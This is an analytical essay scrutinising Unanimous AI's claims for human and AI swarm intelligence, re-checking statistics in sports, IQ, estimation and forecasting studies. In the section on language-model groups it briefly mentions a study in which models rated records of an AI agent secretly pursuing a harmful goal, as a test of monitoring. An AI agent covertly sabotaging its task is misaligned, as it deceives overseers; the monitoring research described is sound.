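Neither score would be unusual for someone guessing by coin toss. The chance of getting seven or more right out of ten is about 17% (176 of 1,024 possible outcomes), and the chance of getting six or more right out of nine is about 25%.

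Two years later, the company announced a better result in *AI Goes 8-2 in Major College Bowls, Crushes ESPN Experts*. If those ten games were even bets, coin flips would do at least as well 5.5% of the time. ESPN's experts got three right, and the company wrote that the fans were "more than twice as intelligent" as the experts. But coin flips would get five right on average, so outscoring the experts on these games is weak evidence of greater intelligence.

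### Which games count

Longer series ought to be more convincing, but several of their headline figures cover only some of the games.

| Series | Games forecast | Correct overall | Games behind the headline figure | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey, 2017–18 | 200 | 61% | 20 | 85% |
| American football, 2019–22 | 1,027 | Not reported | 368 | 62.5% |
| Baseball, 2025 | 59 | 58% | 27 | 78% |
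| Basketball, 2025–26 | 56 | 31 games, with six left unscored | 50 | 62% |

Rosenberg and Willcox (2018), in *Artificial Swarm Intelligence vs Vegas Betting Markets*, had swarms of 25 to 36 fans predict the winners of ten hockey games a week for 20 weeks. The swarms were right 61% of the time, compared with the 55% implied by the betting odds (p = 0.0665). Each week the swarm also chose the forecast it considered most likely to be right. These 20 picks were right 85% of the time, compared with the 62% implied by the odds.

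Choosing the best bets in advance is a legitimate skill, and the paper's body reports both results. But the abstract gives only the 200 games, the 62% and the 85%, so a reader would conclude that the swarms got 170 games right, when they actually got about 122.

The p-value of 0.0057 that Rosenberg and Willcox give for the 20 picks also looks too small. If each pick had a 62% chance of being right, the probability of getting 17 or more right is about 0.024. The probability of 18 or more is about 0.006, so their calculation may have excluded the swarm's actual score of 17. A p-value of 0.024 would still be significant, but it comes from 20 games.

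The football series is by far the largest. Schumann, Rosenberg and Willcox (2023), in *"Human Swarms" of Novice Sports Fans Beat Professional Handicappers*, gathered about 24 fans every week for four seasons. The swarm first predicted each game against the spread. It then ranked the favourites within three groups, which the researchers had formed by the size of the spread. Four rules turned this into bets:

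- Bet against the swarm's pick that had the strongest support of the week.
- Back any underdog the swarm picked with less than 67.5% support.
- Back the top-ranked favourite in the low-spread and medium-spread groups.
- Bet against the bottom-ranked favourite in the same two groups.

The first rule took priority over the last two where they conflicted. The rules selected 368 bets, of which 230 (62.5%) won, significantly above the 55% that the researchers take as the standard for professionals (p = 0.002).

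The betting results don't measure the accuracy of the swarm's forecasts, because whenever the first rule wins a bet, the swarm's own pick was wrong. The paper also gives no overall score for the 1,027 games, so nobody can tell whether the swarms were more accurate than a coin flip before the rules were applied.

It is also unclear when the researchers wrote the rules. They don't say they fixed them before the first season, and they could have chosen a threshold as exact as 67.5% after looking at results. If every game were a coin toss and someone tried 20 unrelated versions of each of four rules, with each version selecting 92 games, the best version of each rule would get about 60% correct by chance. The researchers tightened their significance threshold to account for the ten tests they report, but not for any rules they may have tried and dropped.

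The results were steady over four successive seasons, at 63.1%, 62.9%, 63.6% and 60.4%. This is impressive if the rules date from the first season, because the other three then test them on new data. The steadiness is much less reassuring if the researchers chose the rules after seeing all four seasons. The rules have been in print since 2023, so anyone could now test them by running the same sessions in a new season.

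The baseball study raises a further doubt about reading confidence from a swarm. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), groups of about 20 to 25 fans discussed 59 games on Thinkscape. The researchers classed a forecast as high confidence when the group expected a team to win by at least 1.5 runs. These forecasts were right on 21 of 27 games (78%), well above the 57% the odds implied. The low-confidence forecasts were right on only 13 of 32 (41%), and the researchers suggest betting against them.

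In total, the groups got 34 of 59 forecasts right, when the odds implied about 32. Chance would produce a result at least that good nearly 40% of the time. The groups may have known which of their forecasts to trust, but overall they were barely better than the odds.

The researchers bet against the swarm's strongest pick in football because they thought it showed public overconfidence, but in baseball they trusted the strongest picks and bet against the weak ones. The difference between picking winners and beating a spread might explain some of this reversal, though the high-confidence baseball picks also did well against the spread, at 63%. The theory needs testing on new games before anyone relies on it, because it attributes success to following strong support in one sport and opposing it in another.

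### Basketball and Polymarket

*Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) contains the company's most prominent recent claim, that its groups beat a prediction market. Over 12 weeks, groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans discussed 56 professional games on Thinkscape for five minutes each. They picked a team against the spread and decided whether to risk 10 or 20 points on it. As in earlier Thinkscape sessions, the software turned the chat into an average score, this time from −2 (certain of one team) to +2 (certain of the other).

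The researchers classed the six games that finished within 0.08 of zero as toss-ups and left them out. The groups got 31 of the remaining 50 right, or 62%. Coin flips would do at least as well 5.9% of the time.

A bettor can sensibly skip toss-ups, but the number of games matters when reporting the result. In April, Unanimous AI (2026) announced 62% accuracy "across 56 NBA games", which would mean about 35 correct and a p-value of about 0.04, below the conventional 0.05 threshold that the actual result missed. With the six toss-ups counted, accuracy could be anywhere from 31 of 56 (55%) to 37 of 56 (66%).

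According to the release, only a handful of professionals sustain more than 55% against the spread. Fifty games are too few to show that the fans are among them. The 95% confidence interval for 31 of 50 runs from about 48% to 74%, and someone whose true rate is 55% would get 31 or more right about one time in five. Researchers would need around 300 games to reliably distinguish a true rate of 62% from one of 55%.

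In June, the company announced in a headline that its teams had outperformed prediction markets "by 7 Points", with 62% against Polymarket's 55%. The paper contains no significance test of that difference, and its p-value for Polymarket, 0.062, comes from a different comparison. Rosenberg and colleagues removed the 12 games on which the fans had typed least, which raised the groups' accuracy to 68.4% on the other 38, and compared this with Polymarket's 54.8% on the full set. The resulting p-value is still above the conventional 0.05 threshold. The same method applied to all 50 games gives a p-value of about 0.19.

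Removing quiet discussions could be sensible if the researchers had set the rule beforehand, but the paper doesn't state that they did. In their baseball study, they had also linked accuracy to conversation, but they counted messages per minute and divided the games at the average. In the basketball study, they counted characters per person per minute and removed the bottom quarter. The groups were right on 5 of the 12 quiet games and 26 of the other 38. The paper calls the accuracy on the quiet games significantly lower, but a standard test of the difference (Fisher's exact test) gives a p-value of about 0.17.

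Polymarket's score of 54.8% is also puzzling, because no whole number of correct picks out of 50 gives that percentage. Getting 23 out of 42 right would, so some games may have lacked a matching market.

More importantly, the score is based on which team attracted more contracts, but the market's forecast is the price. Rosenberg and colleagues write that 100 shares in the groups' chosen team cost roughly $49 to $51, so traders considered nearly every game an even bet, as expected when the spread is set to make games even. Marking the market wrong when a team priced at 51 cents loses penalises it by treating a near-even forecast as a confident pick.

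A better comparison would turn each group's position into a probability, record the market price at the same moment, and calculate a Brier score for both. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did this with AI models in place of people, recording Polymarket's price alongside each of 44 forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup. The same comparison could still be made for the basketball study if the company has kept the times of its sessions. Counting the games on which the swarm and the market disagreed would also help, because the games on which they agreed can't show which of them forecasts better.

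### Who the experts were

The "experts" in these comparisons varied widely. ESPN's were journalists and commentators who publish picks for an audience, and nobody showed that they had a record of beating the spread. The company judged the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight on three picks, one of which was correct. Accounts of how the racing experts did at the 2016 Derby disagree. Digital Trends reports that none of the experts at Churchill Downs racecourse had picked the winner, while Emerj's *"Swarm Intelligence" Correctly Predicted a Superfecta* reports that one of five had.

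Bookmakers are harder to beat, but the comparison is easy to misread. The company wrote in *New Study* (2026) that its basketball groups had outperformed "the expected Vegas odds (50% accuracy)". That figure is the accuracy expected from random guesses against a point spread, which the bookmaker sets to make the two sides even. It does not measure how well bookmakers pick winners. Beating 50% over many games is difficult because the spread already reflects public information about the teams, but short runs above 50% are common.

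The football study compared its swarms with figures for professional bettors taken from other sources, and none of those bettors forecast the same games. The 55% is a rule of thumb for what professionals achieve, and the 58% that the researchers give for the very best comes from press reports about one gambler, Billy Walters. Such figures describe careers, in which bettors have to find someone willing to take their bets at good odds. The swarms didn't have to do this, because their profits were simulated.

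Rosenberg and Willcox mention an earlier study of 50 English Premier League matches in which swarms did better than a statistical model used by the BBC. Good results against the spread don't require a group of people, however. *Penalized Regression Models for the NBA* (2013) describes a regression, trained on the first 820 games of the 2010–11 season, that bet on later games whenever its prediction differed from the spread by more than three points. It won 57.2% of 290 bets, a lower rate than the fans' 62% but over almost six times as many games. This was the best result among three methods, and it covers only one season.

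### The fans' own vote

The baseline that isolates the effect of swarming is the majority vote of the same fans' private answers. None of these opponents is that baseline, but most of the studies had the data to calculate it. The 75 college football fans filled in a survey, the hockey fans filled one in every week, and the basketball fans each made a personal prediction before every discussion.

The basketball study compares its groups with individual forecasters rather than with a majority vote. The 43 people who had forecast at least 12 games were right 52% of the time on average, and the groups did better than 36 of them. The difference between the groups and these individuals was not significant (p = 0.071). A vote of 25 people who are each right 52% of the time, and who err independently, would be right about 58% of the time. Shared errors could make the real figure lower, but the researchers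 could have counted the votes and reported it. The football paper reports no survey.

The fantasy football study by Rosenberg and colleagues is an exception. Its groups chose five players a week within a budget, and their choices averaged 86.8 points, compared with 74.2 for the most popular choices in a survey of the same fans (p < 0.001). The two methods chose the same player 40 times out of 55. In the other 15 cases, the swarm's player scored more points 13 times and fewer twice.

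This is the right comparison, and the swarm clearly won. But the vote was an unusually weak baseline, since the median fan alone scored 77.2. Each fan could plan a whole team, saving money on one position to spend on another. The vote broke up those plans by taking the most popular player in each position separately. In two of the 11 weeks, the resulting team exceeded the budget and the researchers had to alter it. The swarm knew its remaining budget before every choice. A fairer vote would have let the fans choose among complete teams.

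## Trials of conversational swarms

Members of a conversational swarm can give reasons, so one person who has worked out an answer can convince others. Unanimous AI has tested these swarms on a jar of gumballs, an IQ test, fantasy football and brainstorming, and each time it reported that they did better than the comparison method. In three of the four trials that method was a survey, in which nobody talks, so the better results could come from talking, from talking in small rooms, or from the AI agents that connect the rooms.

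### One jar of gumballs

In the 2023 study *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study*, 241 people looked at a photograph of a jar of 659 gumballs and estimated the number by choosing from ten options. They did this both in a survey and as a swarm, with up to four minutes for each. The software divided the swarm into 47 rooms of five or six people, and an agent in each room passed the room's leading answers and reasons to a neighbouring room. The average individual was off by 361 gumballs (55%), the mean of the survey answers by 163 (25%) and the swarm by 82 (12%).

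The swarm had half the error of the survey mean, but only on one jar. Two equally good methods would each come closer about half the time, so a single win is weak evidence that one is better. The researchers' p-value (below 0.001) doesn't strengthen this evidence, because it compares the swarm with the average individual. It reflects how much 241 people's errors varied, and can't show how much swarms' errors vary because 241 people in one swarm produce only one estimate. Rosenberg later wrote that "groups" had an "average" error of 12%, although there was only one group.

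The researchers don't report the median of the survey answers, but the source of their photograph offers an indirect guide. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, had asked 602 people to guess the same jar and smaller groups to guess four other jars, which held between 54 and 27,852 objects. Most people guessed too low, while a few very high guesses pulled the mean up. The researchers fitted two formulas to this pattern, in which J is the true number and ln is the natural logarithm:

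median = exp(0.87 ln J + 0.68)

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = 0.16 ln J − 0.30

For 659 gumballs, these give a median of about 560, which is 15% too low, and a mean of about 735, which is 12% too high. Either would have been much closer than the survey mean in the 2023 study, and about as close as the swarm's estimate. This is only a rough guide, because Kao and colleagues found that the guesses for this jar did not fit the distribution assumed in their formulas. Their participants could also give any number, while the 241 people had to choose from ten options.

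The list of ten answers may have made the survey less accurate. The researchers drew the options from the earlier guesses, some of them very high, and anyone who carelessly chose a high option would have raised the mean. The swarm's estimate weighted each option by its support in the chat, so a high number that nobody defended would have counted for little. Taking the median of the survey answers would have had much the same effect.

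### An IQ test for groups

The IQ study, *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), used many more questions. It gave groups of about 35 people Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard reasoning test. Each item shows a set of patterns with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks that piece from eight options. Each group was divided into seven rooms of five and had up to four minutes per item. The software selected the answer with the strongest support in the chat.

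The researchers call items 19 to 36 the hardest half, so they apparently used 36 items. They don't state how many groups took part, but they may have divided the items among several, since the whole test could take nearly two and a half hours at four minutes an item.

To turn a group's score into an IQ, the researchers had 35 other people take the test alone. These people got 45.7% of the items right on average, with a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. The researchers defined their average as an IQ of 100 and counted each standard deviation as 15 points:

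IQ = 100 + 15 × (percentage correct − 45.7) ÷ 18.6

The swarms averaged 80.5%, which gives an IQ of 128. But this score compares the groups with 35 paid online participants, rather than with the large population sample used for an ordinary IQ score. Chance variation among those 35 people alone creates a margin of error of about eight points either way. An individual's IQ is also informative because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The swarms took only one kind of test, so their score can't show whether they would also be good at other tasks, such as planning a budget.

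None of the 35 people scored as high as the average swarm. Rosenberg's standard for collective superintelligence compares a group with its own members, but the swarms' members never took the test alone, so this result can't show whether the swarms met it. The score of 100 is the average of people who were in none of the groups, but his 2025 chapter describes it as the score of "the median individual in each group".

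The researchers also estimated what voting would achieve without discussion. They drew tests at random from the 35, sorted them into six imaginary rooms, took the most popular answer in each room and then the most popular answer across the rooms. Over 10,000 repetitions, this method answered 64.1% of items correctly, equivalent to an IQ of 115. Voting without discussion would therefore produce more than half of the swarms' 28-point IQ advantage, and the remaining 13 points were statistically significant (p = 0.008).

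Voting in two stages probably made this baseline slightly too weak. For example, 25 independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach 85% accuracy by voting directly, but only 81% if they vote in five rooms of five and each room then casts one vote.

Even so, the difficult items are good evidence that talking helped. On the hardest half of the test, individuals were right 29.5% of the time and swarms 70.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues plot one item on which a wrong answer led at first and the right one took a lasting lead after 106 seconds. They chose the example, but it fits what should happen when one member finds the rule behind a pattern and the others can check the explanation. They also report that graphical swarms, whose members can't explain their answers to each other, gained only 14 points on the same test in 2019. Voting gained about as much in the conversational study,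 although the two studies used different groups.

Some of the gain may have come from groups making up for members who put in little effort. People who are paid to take a long test alone can save time by guessing. The researchers removed those who seemed to guess at random, but others may have tried only a little. In a room of five, two people who are trying can supply the answer for three who aren't. A company whose employees already work hard on their own might therefore gain less.

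### Fantasy football and brainstorming

The fantasy football swarms easily beat a vote, but the vote was badly suited to choosing a team within a budget, so the individual fans are a better comparison. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the swarm outscored the median fan in 8 of 11 weeks. If the two methods were equally good, the swarm would do at least this well about one time in nine, though the researchers found a significant difference using a test that also counts the size of each win. The fans always filled in the survey first and then spent about 20 more minutes choosing players as a swarm, so extra thought could explain some of the improvement.

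The brainstorming study measured only opinions. In *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues asked two groups of about 75 people to imagine that their company was stuck with a large stock of traffic cones and to think of other products it could sell them as. The groups then did the same for toilet plungers. Each group spent 12 minutes on one object in a single large chat room and 12 minutes on the other in 15 linked rooms of five. One group started in the large room and the other in the linked rooms, to keep the order from favouring either method.

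Afterwards, 147 people compared the two methods, and 75% preferred the linked rooms overall. Between 66% and 88% chose the linked rooms on each specific question, such as which method felt more productive and which made them feel more heard. These preferences matter because employees who feel ignored may stop contributing. But the researchers didn't count the ideas or have anyone rate them, so the finding that linked rooms "surfaced better answers" rests on the participants' opinions. Independent judges could still rate the ideas from the transcripts without knowing which method had produced them.

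A single room of 75 people was also a weak comparison. Rosenberg himself argues that conversation breaks down in groups of more than about ten, and people would probably feel more heard in a room of five even if no agent linked it to other rooms.

Two earlier trials measured how much people contributed. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, groups of 25 made 30% more contributions in linked rooms than in ordinary chat. Groups of 48 contributed 51% more content, and the gap between the most and least talkative members was 37% smaller. These measurements are firmer evidence of wider participation than a survey of feelings, but they don't show that the extra messages were useful. Small rooms alone could again be the cause, since people with fewer messages to read have more time to write.

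### The missing comparison

| Trial | What the swarm was compared with | Outcome | Swarm results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumballs | Survey of the same people | Distance from the truth | 1 estimate |
| IQ test | Survey of 35 other people | Items correct | Number of groups not stated |
| Fantasy football | Survey of the same people | Points scored | 11 weekly teams |
| Brainstorming | One large chat room | Participants' opinions | 2 sessions |

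None of these trials compared linked rooms with unlinked rooms whose answers the researchers then averaged or put to a vote. This comparison would show what the agents add, and the company could run it by switching the agents off in a random half of its sessions.

In the IQ study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the gain came from dividing people into small groups or from passing information between the groups. They tried to answer this with their imaginary rooms, but the people in those rooms had never spoken to each other. The 13-point difference therefore combines the effects of discussion, of the links between groups, and of giving more weight to people who argued with conviction.

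Discussion groups can reduce error by about half without being linked. When Navajas and colleagues averaged the answers from just four separate discussions, the error was 49% lower than that of the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. The gumball swarm's error was 50% lower than that of its survey mean. The questions and baselines differed, so the closeness of the two figures is a coincidence.

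Sharing numbers may also help people estimate the contents of a jar, even if nobody offers a good argument. Kao and colleagues showed 602 participants a made-up average of other people's guesses and let them revise their own. People responded more strongly when the average was above their guess than when it was well below it. Since most people guess too low, this tendency would move many of them towards the truth. It could improve a swarm's estimates for jars without helping on questions where people don't usually guess too low.

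Links between rooms should help most when a correct answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Suppose each of seven rooms has a 40% chance of including someone who can solve a puzzle, and everyone accepts the solution once they hear it. Without links, a majority of the rooms will have the right answer only 29% of the time, though the right answer may still win a vote without a majority if the other rooms choose different wrong answers. If the agents carry every solution to every room, the group will be right 97% of the time.

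Nobody can prove a guess about gumballs in the same way, so linking the rooms could spread mistakes. If the errors of 47 rooms are independent and have a standard deviation of 30%, the standard error of their average is about 4%. If messages between the rooms raise the correlation between their errors to 0.3 without making any room more accurate, the standard error rises to about 17%. Linked rooms might therefore do better than unlinked rooms on the IQ test but worse at estimating the number of gumballs in the jar.

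The effect of discussion is hard to judge without a control group, as two other results show. In the session with 81 Republican voters, about 60 favoured Ron DeSantis at the start and 55 did at the end, so an initial poll would have chosen the same candidate. In the basketball study, Rosenberg and colleagues link more conversation to better forecasts, but people may have had more to say about the games they understood best.

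Company staff wrote all four main studies, with co-authors from Carnegie Mellon University on all but the gumball study. Company staff also wrote the later studies in which Thinkscape groups forecast baseball and basketball games, so those are not independent replications.

### What the agents pass on

The effect of the links also depends on which views the agents carry, and the trials selected those views differently. In the gumball study, each agent passed on its room's most popular answers. In the brainstorming study, the software selected from all the rooms' available ideas those most likely to challenge the receiving room. Each room received an idea every 30 to 60 seconds, or roughly 12 to 24 in a session.

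Sending a room popular answers shows its members what other people think, but may also encourage conformity. Challenging ideas could keep the room from settling too early, but they give members a distorted picture of the whole group. If nine rooms favour one product and a tenth objects, each of the nine might hear only the objection, which would be accurate about the tenth room but misleading about the other eight.

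None of these studies reports checking the agents' messages against what people in the sending room had written. The IQ study comes closest. For one item, it charts when agents carried arguments for the right answer between rooms and whether anyone in the receiving room had already argued for it, but the chart doesn't show whether the agents reported the arguments faithfully. Because the software records the conversations, independent readers could compare a random sample of messages with the chat that came before them and score each message for accuracy and omissions.

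## Groups that include AI agents, and groups compared with AI alone

Rosenberg's recent argument for swarms depends on contributor agents, which bring outside facts into a group's discussion. Rosenberg also assumes that human groups can keep pace with AI, and that people will stay in charge when AI agents join the group. Two baseball trials tested what such an agent adds. Other researchers have tried similar group methods on language models alone.

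### Two baseball trials

In 2024, Rosenberg and colleagues ran ten sessions in which 25 people chose players for a fantasy baseball contest. In half the sessions, each small room had an "Infobot", an AI agent that had baseball statistics and answered members' questions. According to the abstract on The Living Library's page for *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making*, the groups outscored 72% of the people surveyed individually. Groups with Infobots scored slightly higher than those without, but the difference was not significant.

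Five sessions of each kind were enough to detect only a large effect, so the Infobots may have helped a little. Later accounts omit the comparison. In his 2025 chapter, Rosenberg describes the rooms as if they all had a contributor agent. He reports that the groups reached the 73rd percentile and that 87% of participants thought the Infobot's information had strengthened their decisions (the abstract gives 85%). A reader could easily conclude that the agents had produced the high scores.

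The Infobots seemed to even out the conversation, as members' contributions varied less when one was present (p = 0.039). Perhaps people with facts available were more willing to speak.

The 2026 trial by Schumann and colleagues was a better test of accuracy. On five days in August, they recruited between 24 and 32 baseball fans and divided them at random into rooms of four or five. The fans forecast 34 games, with four and a half minutes for each. For half of the questions, they predicted which team would win and by how much, and for the rest, whether the two teams' total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line. For every question, half the rooms had an agent that could search the web without being asked, and the rooms swapped conditions after each question.

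This design avoids several problems in the company's earlier studies. The same people worked with and without the agent, they had equal time, and rooms were randomly assigned to use the agent first or second. The table excludes ties and forecasts that were too close to call.

| Question | Rooms | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy implied by the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | With agent | 42 | 13 | 76.4% | 56.2% |
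| Winner | People only | 33 | 22 | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| Total runs | With agent | 21 | 30 | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| Total runs | People only | 22 | 27 | 44.9% | 52.8% |

The agent produced a 25% reduction in the mean absolute error of forecasts of the winner (p = 0.006), but had no detectable effect on forecasts of total runs (p = 0.481).

Schumann and colleagues also analysed both kinds of question in one model. The agent's estimated benefit on winners was the same size but no longer significant (p = 0.073), and the difference between the two kinds of question also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The combined model is probably less precise because it includes the run totals, which were harder to predict, so the result from analysing winners separately is still worth taking seriously. But the trial doesn't establish that the agent helps with one kind of forecast and not the other.

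The researchers suggest that the agent helped only where the fans already had some skill. This would explain the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data. The opposite is also plausible, since people who know little have the most to gain from information. Testing the idea would require groups that differ in skill but answer the same questions.

The bookmakers' odds in the last column of the table give another reason for caution. The teams that the assisted rooms picked had an average chance of 56.2%, compared with 55.1% for the teams that the other rooms picked. On those odds, the assisted rooms should have done about one percentage point better, but they did 16 points better. Either the agent found information that the bookmakers had missed, or luck contributed a good deal.

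The 58 assisted forecasts of winners covered only about 17 games, with three or four rooms forecasting each, so luck could easily matter. The statistical model allowed some games to be harder to predict than others, but it assumed that the agent helped equally on all of them. If the agent found the same useful fact about a pitcher in every room, that one piece of luck could produce several correct forecasts.

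### Help from an AI is not the same as swarming

Even if the whole gain is real, it is evidence that an informed assistant helps a small group, not evidence for swarming. Both sets of rooms held the same kind of conversation, so any benefit from people reacting to one another was present in both. The paper also describes no links between rooms, and such links would have carried the agent's facts into the rooms meant to go without them.

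The facts might have helped people just as much without any discussion. For example, if the agent reports that a team's best hitter is injured, five people who each read this on a survey page could all adjust their forecasts, and the average would improve. To find out whether discussion helps people use the facts, researchers would need to give the same facts to people who answer separately.

The trial also didn't test how well the AI forecast the games alone. If the agent's language model could pick 76% of the winners alone, the people added nothing to its accuracy. If it could pick only 60%, the mixed group did better than either people or AI, which is what Rosenberg hopes for. This test would have been easy to run, because the model could have answered the same questions before each game.

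Groups that combine people and AI can do better than either alone, as Zöller and colleagues found with medical diagnoses. But their study pooled answers given separately, so it supports combining people with AI but doesn't show that they need to interact.

### Swarms made only of language models

Researchers can also test whether a group still gains without people in it. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested what they call artificial swarm intelligence in language models. The models never saw one another's answers, so this was independent aggregation in the terms used here.

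Brenne and Meske gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation problems. Five required rough reasoning about large quantities, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway. In the other three, the models saw past figures for an unnamed company and had to estimate a later one, such as its average share price in 2024. The researchers had first tried celebrities' ages and historical dates, but the models recalled or looked up the answers. Each model answered every problem 30 times. A mixed crowd also gave 30 answers, ten from each model.

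For the mixed crowd, the mean had a smaller error than the typical answer on all eight problems. The mean's error can never be larger than the typical answer's, so only the size of the reduction is informative. It was largest for the subway problem, where the error fell from 110% to 72%. For one share price, averaging Claude's answers did not reduce the error, apparently because they were all too low and no errors cancelled out. The true price was about $185, and Claude's median answer was $145.

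Mixing the models reduced the average error across the eight problems, but its advantage over Gemini depended on one of them. The mean estimate of the mixed crowd was off by 22% on average, compared with 29% for GPT-5, 32% for Claude and 61% for Gemini. Without the subway problem, Gemini alone was off by 12% and the mixed crowd by 15%.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues applied the procedure from their experiments with people to three small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model answered alone and wrote a short justification. Groups of three, with one model from each company, then exchanged brief chat messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. In three of the four studies, each model answered alone again afterwards.

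The four studies covered very different tasks:

- estimating the number of plastic disks in a jar, from 14 photographs;
- judging 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of which the conference had rejected;
- reading 50 records of an AI agent at work and rating how suspicious its behaviour was, when in half of them it was secretly pursuing a harmful goal;
- forecasting the 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup.

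On all four tasks, a group's agreed answer was more accurate than the average of its members' first answers. Some of the reported p-values are implausibly small, down to about 10⁻⁸³, because they come from resampling the same answers thousands of times. The researchers base their claims on item-by-item comparisons, which give less extreme but still convincing results. Discussion improved the forecasts for 31 of the 44 football events (p = 0.0016) and the ratings for 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage (p = 0.0004).

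The average squared error on the jars (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 0.195 to 0.164, but a typical group was still wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The human swarm that estimated the gumballs was off by 12%, but it estimated only one jar.

The football forecasts were much better. The groups' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of Polymarket's prices, which are set by people betting real money, although 44 events are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the market. The three models were cheap and were given only the teams' names and the format of the question. They had no web search, and their training data ended between May 2024 and July 2025, while Polymarket's traders knew about recent results and injuries.

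Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tested groups of three copies of the same model on the jars and on 20 of the conference papers. Discussion gave these groups no better answers than averaging their separate ones. The mixed groups did worse than their best member on three of the four tasks. Gemini alone did better on the jars and the football, and Claude alone did better on the papers. Because the best model changed from task to task, nobody could have known in advance which one to trust.

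*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of AI models that compare one another's answers in pairs. Models that have judged well before have more influence. The network scored 85.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of the same models. The company that sells the network ran this test. Beating a majority vote also doesn't show that the network beats its best member.

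If machines gain from the same kind of discussion as people, that gain can't by itself keep people ahead. Anyone who can gather 100 people for a swarm can also run several language models at any hour, usually for much less money. People may keep the advantage of diversity, because employees have different histories, whereas copies of one model all have the same training. This helps only on questions where those histories include information the models lack, such as what a customer said last week.

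### Human crowds and AI forecasters

Forecasting is the best task for comparing human crowds with AI, because neither can look up the answer. In the X-ray study, CheXMax roughly matched the swarms of radiologists, but it was built for a single purpose. The AI systems that now compete with human forecasters answer questions about elections, wars and markets.

In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead of AI systems. It projected that AI systems could overtake its wider community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes how Metaculus's own bots did in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest. The bot it cites for the spring came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but many entrants answer only a few questions, and 33rd place is below the middle of the 54 who answered most of them.

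Specialised systems did better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in one of this year's Cups and a system from the startup Preseen came third. Then, on 5 September, an AI won the Cup for the first time, and AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

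One Cup is weak evidence because it has only about fifty questions and luck affects the rankings. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. ForecastBench provides a firmer comparison. It regularly sets new questions for AI systems and for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

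That median is itself the judgement of a very skilled crowd, and a swarm of ordinary fans or employees would have to do at least as well to keep pace. None of these reports mentions a human swarm among the competitors, so they don't rule out a swarm beating both the superforecasters and the machines. Unanimous AI's most prominent forecasting claim, a lead of three or four basketball games over Polymarket, is far too little evidence to make that likely.

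The methods used by AI forecasters and human groups are also becoming more alike. Hindustan Times reports that some of the best AI forecasters combine models from different companies, give them different parts of a question to research, and have them debate the answer. Thinkscape does something similar with people, but it is slower because a group has to meet for each question. Organisations are already buying AI forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the startup Mantic supplies a large American company with forecasts of regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government.

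People may still be better than AI at forecasting the effects of a choice. For example, a government deciding whether to cut police budgets wants to know how the cut would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems were significantly worse at these conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they were still behind the top superforecasters. Managers and officials most need answers to conditional questions, but the published swarm forecasts are mostly about sport and markets and do not test them.

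The premise that human groups can keep pace with AI therefore looks weak for ordinary forecasts of the next few months. Rosenberg can answer that people should join forces with AI instead of racing against it, but his argument then depends on how much control people keep when they do.

### Who controls a mixed group

Rosenberg argues that people keep control because they decide which of the agents' facts to accept. But he doesn't report how often people reject one, and language models also help select which points to pass between rooms.

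Schumann and colleagues found that the agent wrote 18% of the messages in its rooms, slightly fewer per minute than each person did, and that people wrote as much with it as without it. This suggests that it didn't crowd anyone out. However, it could still have influenced decisions, because a single message can change one.

The company probably also has the data to measure influence. Thinkscape scored every member's view throughout each discussion, so researchers could measure how much the scores changed from just before a message to just after it, and compare messages from an agent with messages from people. If members' views moved three times as far after the agent's messages, its influence would be far out of proportion to its share of the conversation.

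People ought to change their minds when they learn something relevant, so high influence would be a problem for control only if they couldn't tell good help from bad. In 77% of survey responses from the 2026 trial, participants said that their groups had made their smartest forecasts with the agent. Yet the assisted rooms did no better on run totals, which were half of the questions. The fantasy baseball players also praised the Infobot without scoring significantly higher. The surveys did not cover each kind of question separately, so participants may have been thinking of the forecasts on which the agent did help. But their approval alone can't show that they would notice a misleading agent.

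Researchers could test this directly by having the agent give a false or outdated statistic in some randomly chosen rooms and recording how often members challenged it. They would need to tell participants afterwards. Neither baseball trial included such a test or measured whether people deferred to the agent because it was an AI. They might not, since Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI model's predictions too little weight. But radiologists are experts reading images in their own field, whereas members of a company-wide swarm will often hear claims they can't judge.

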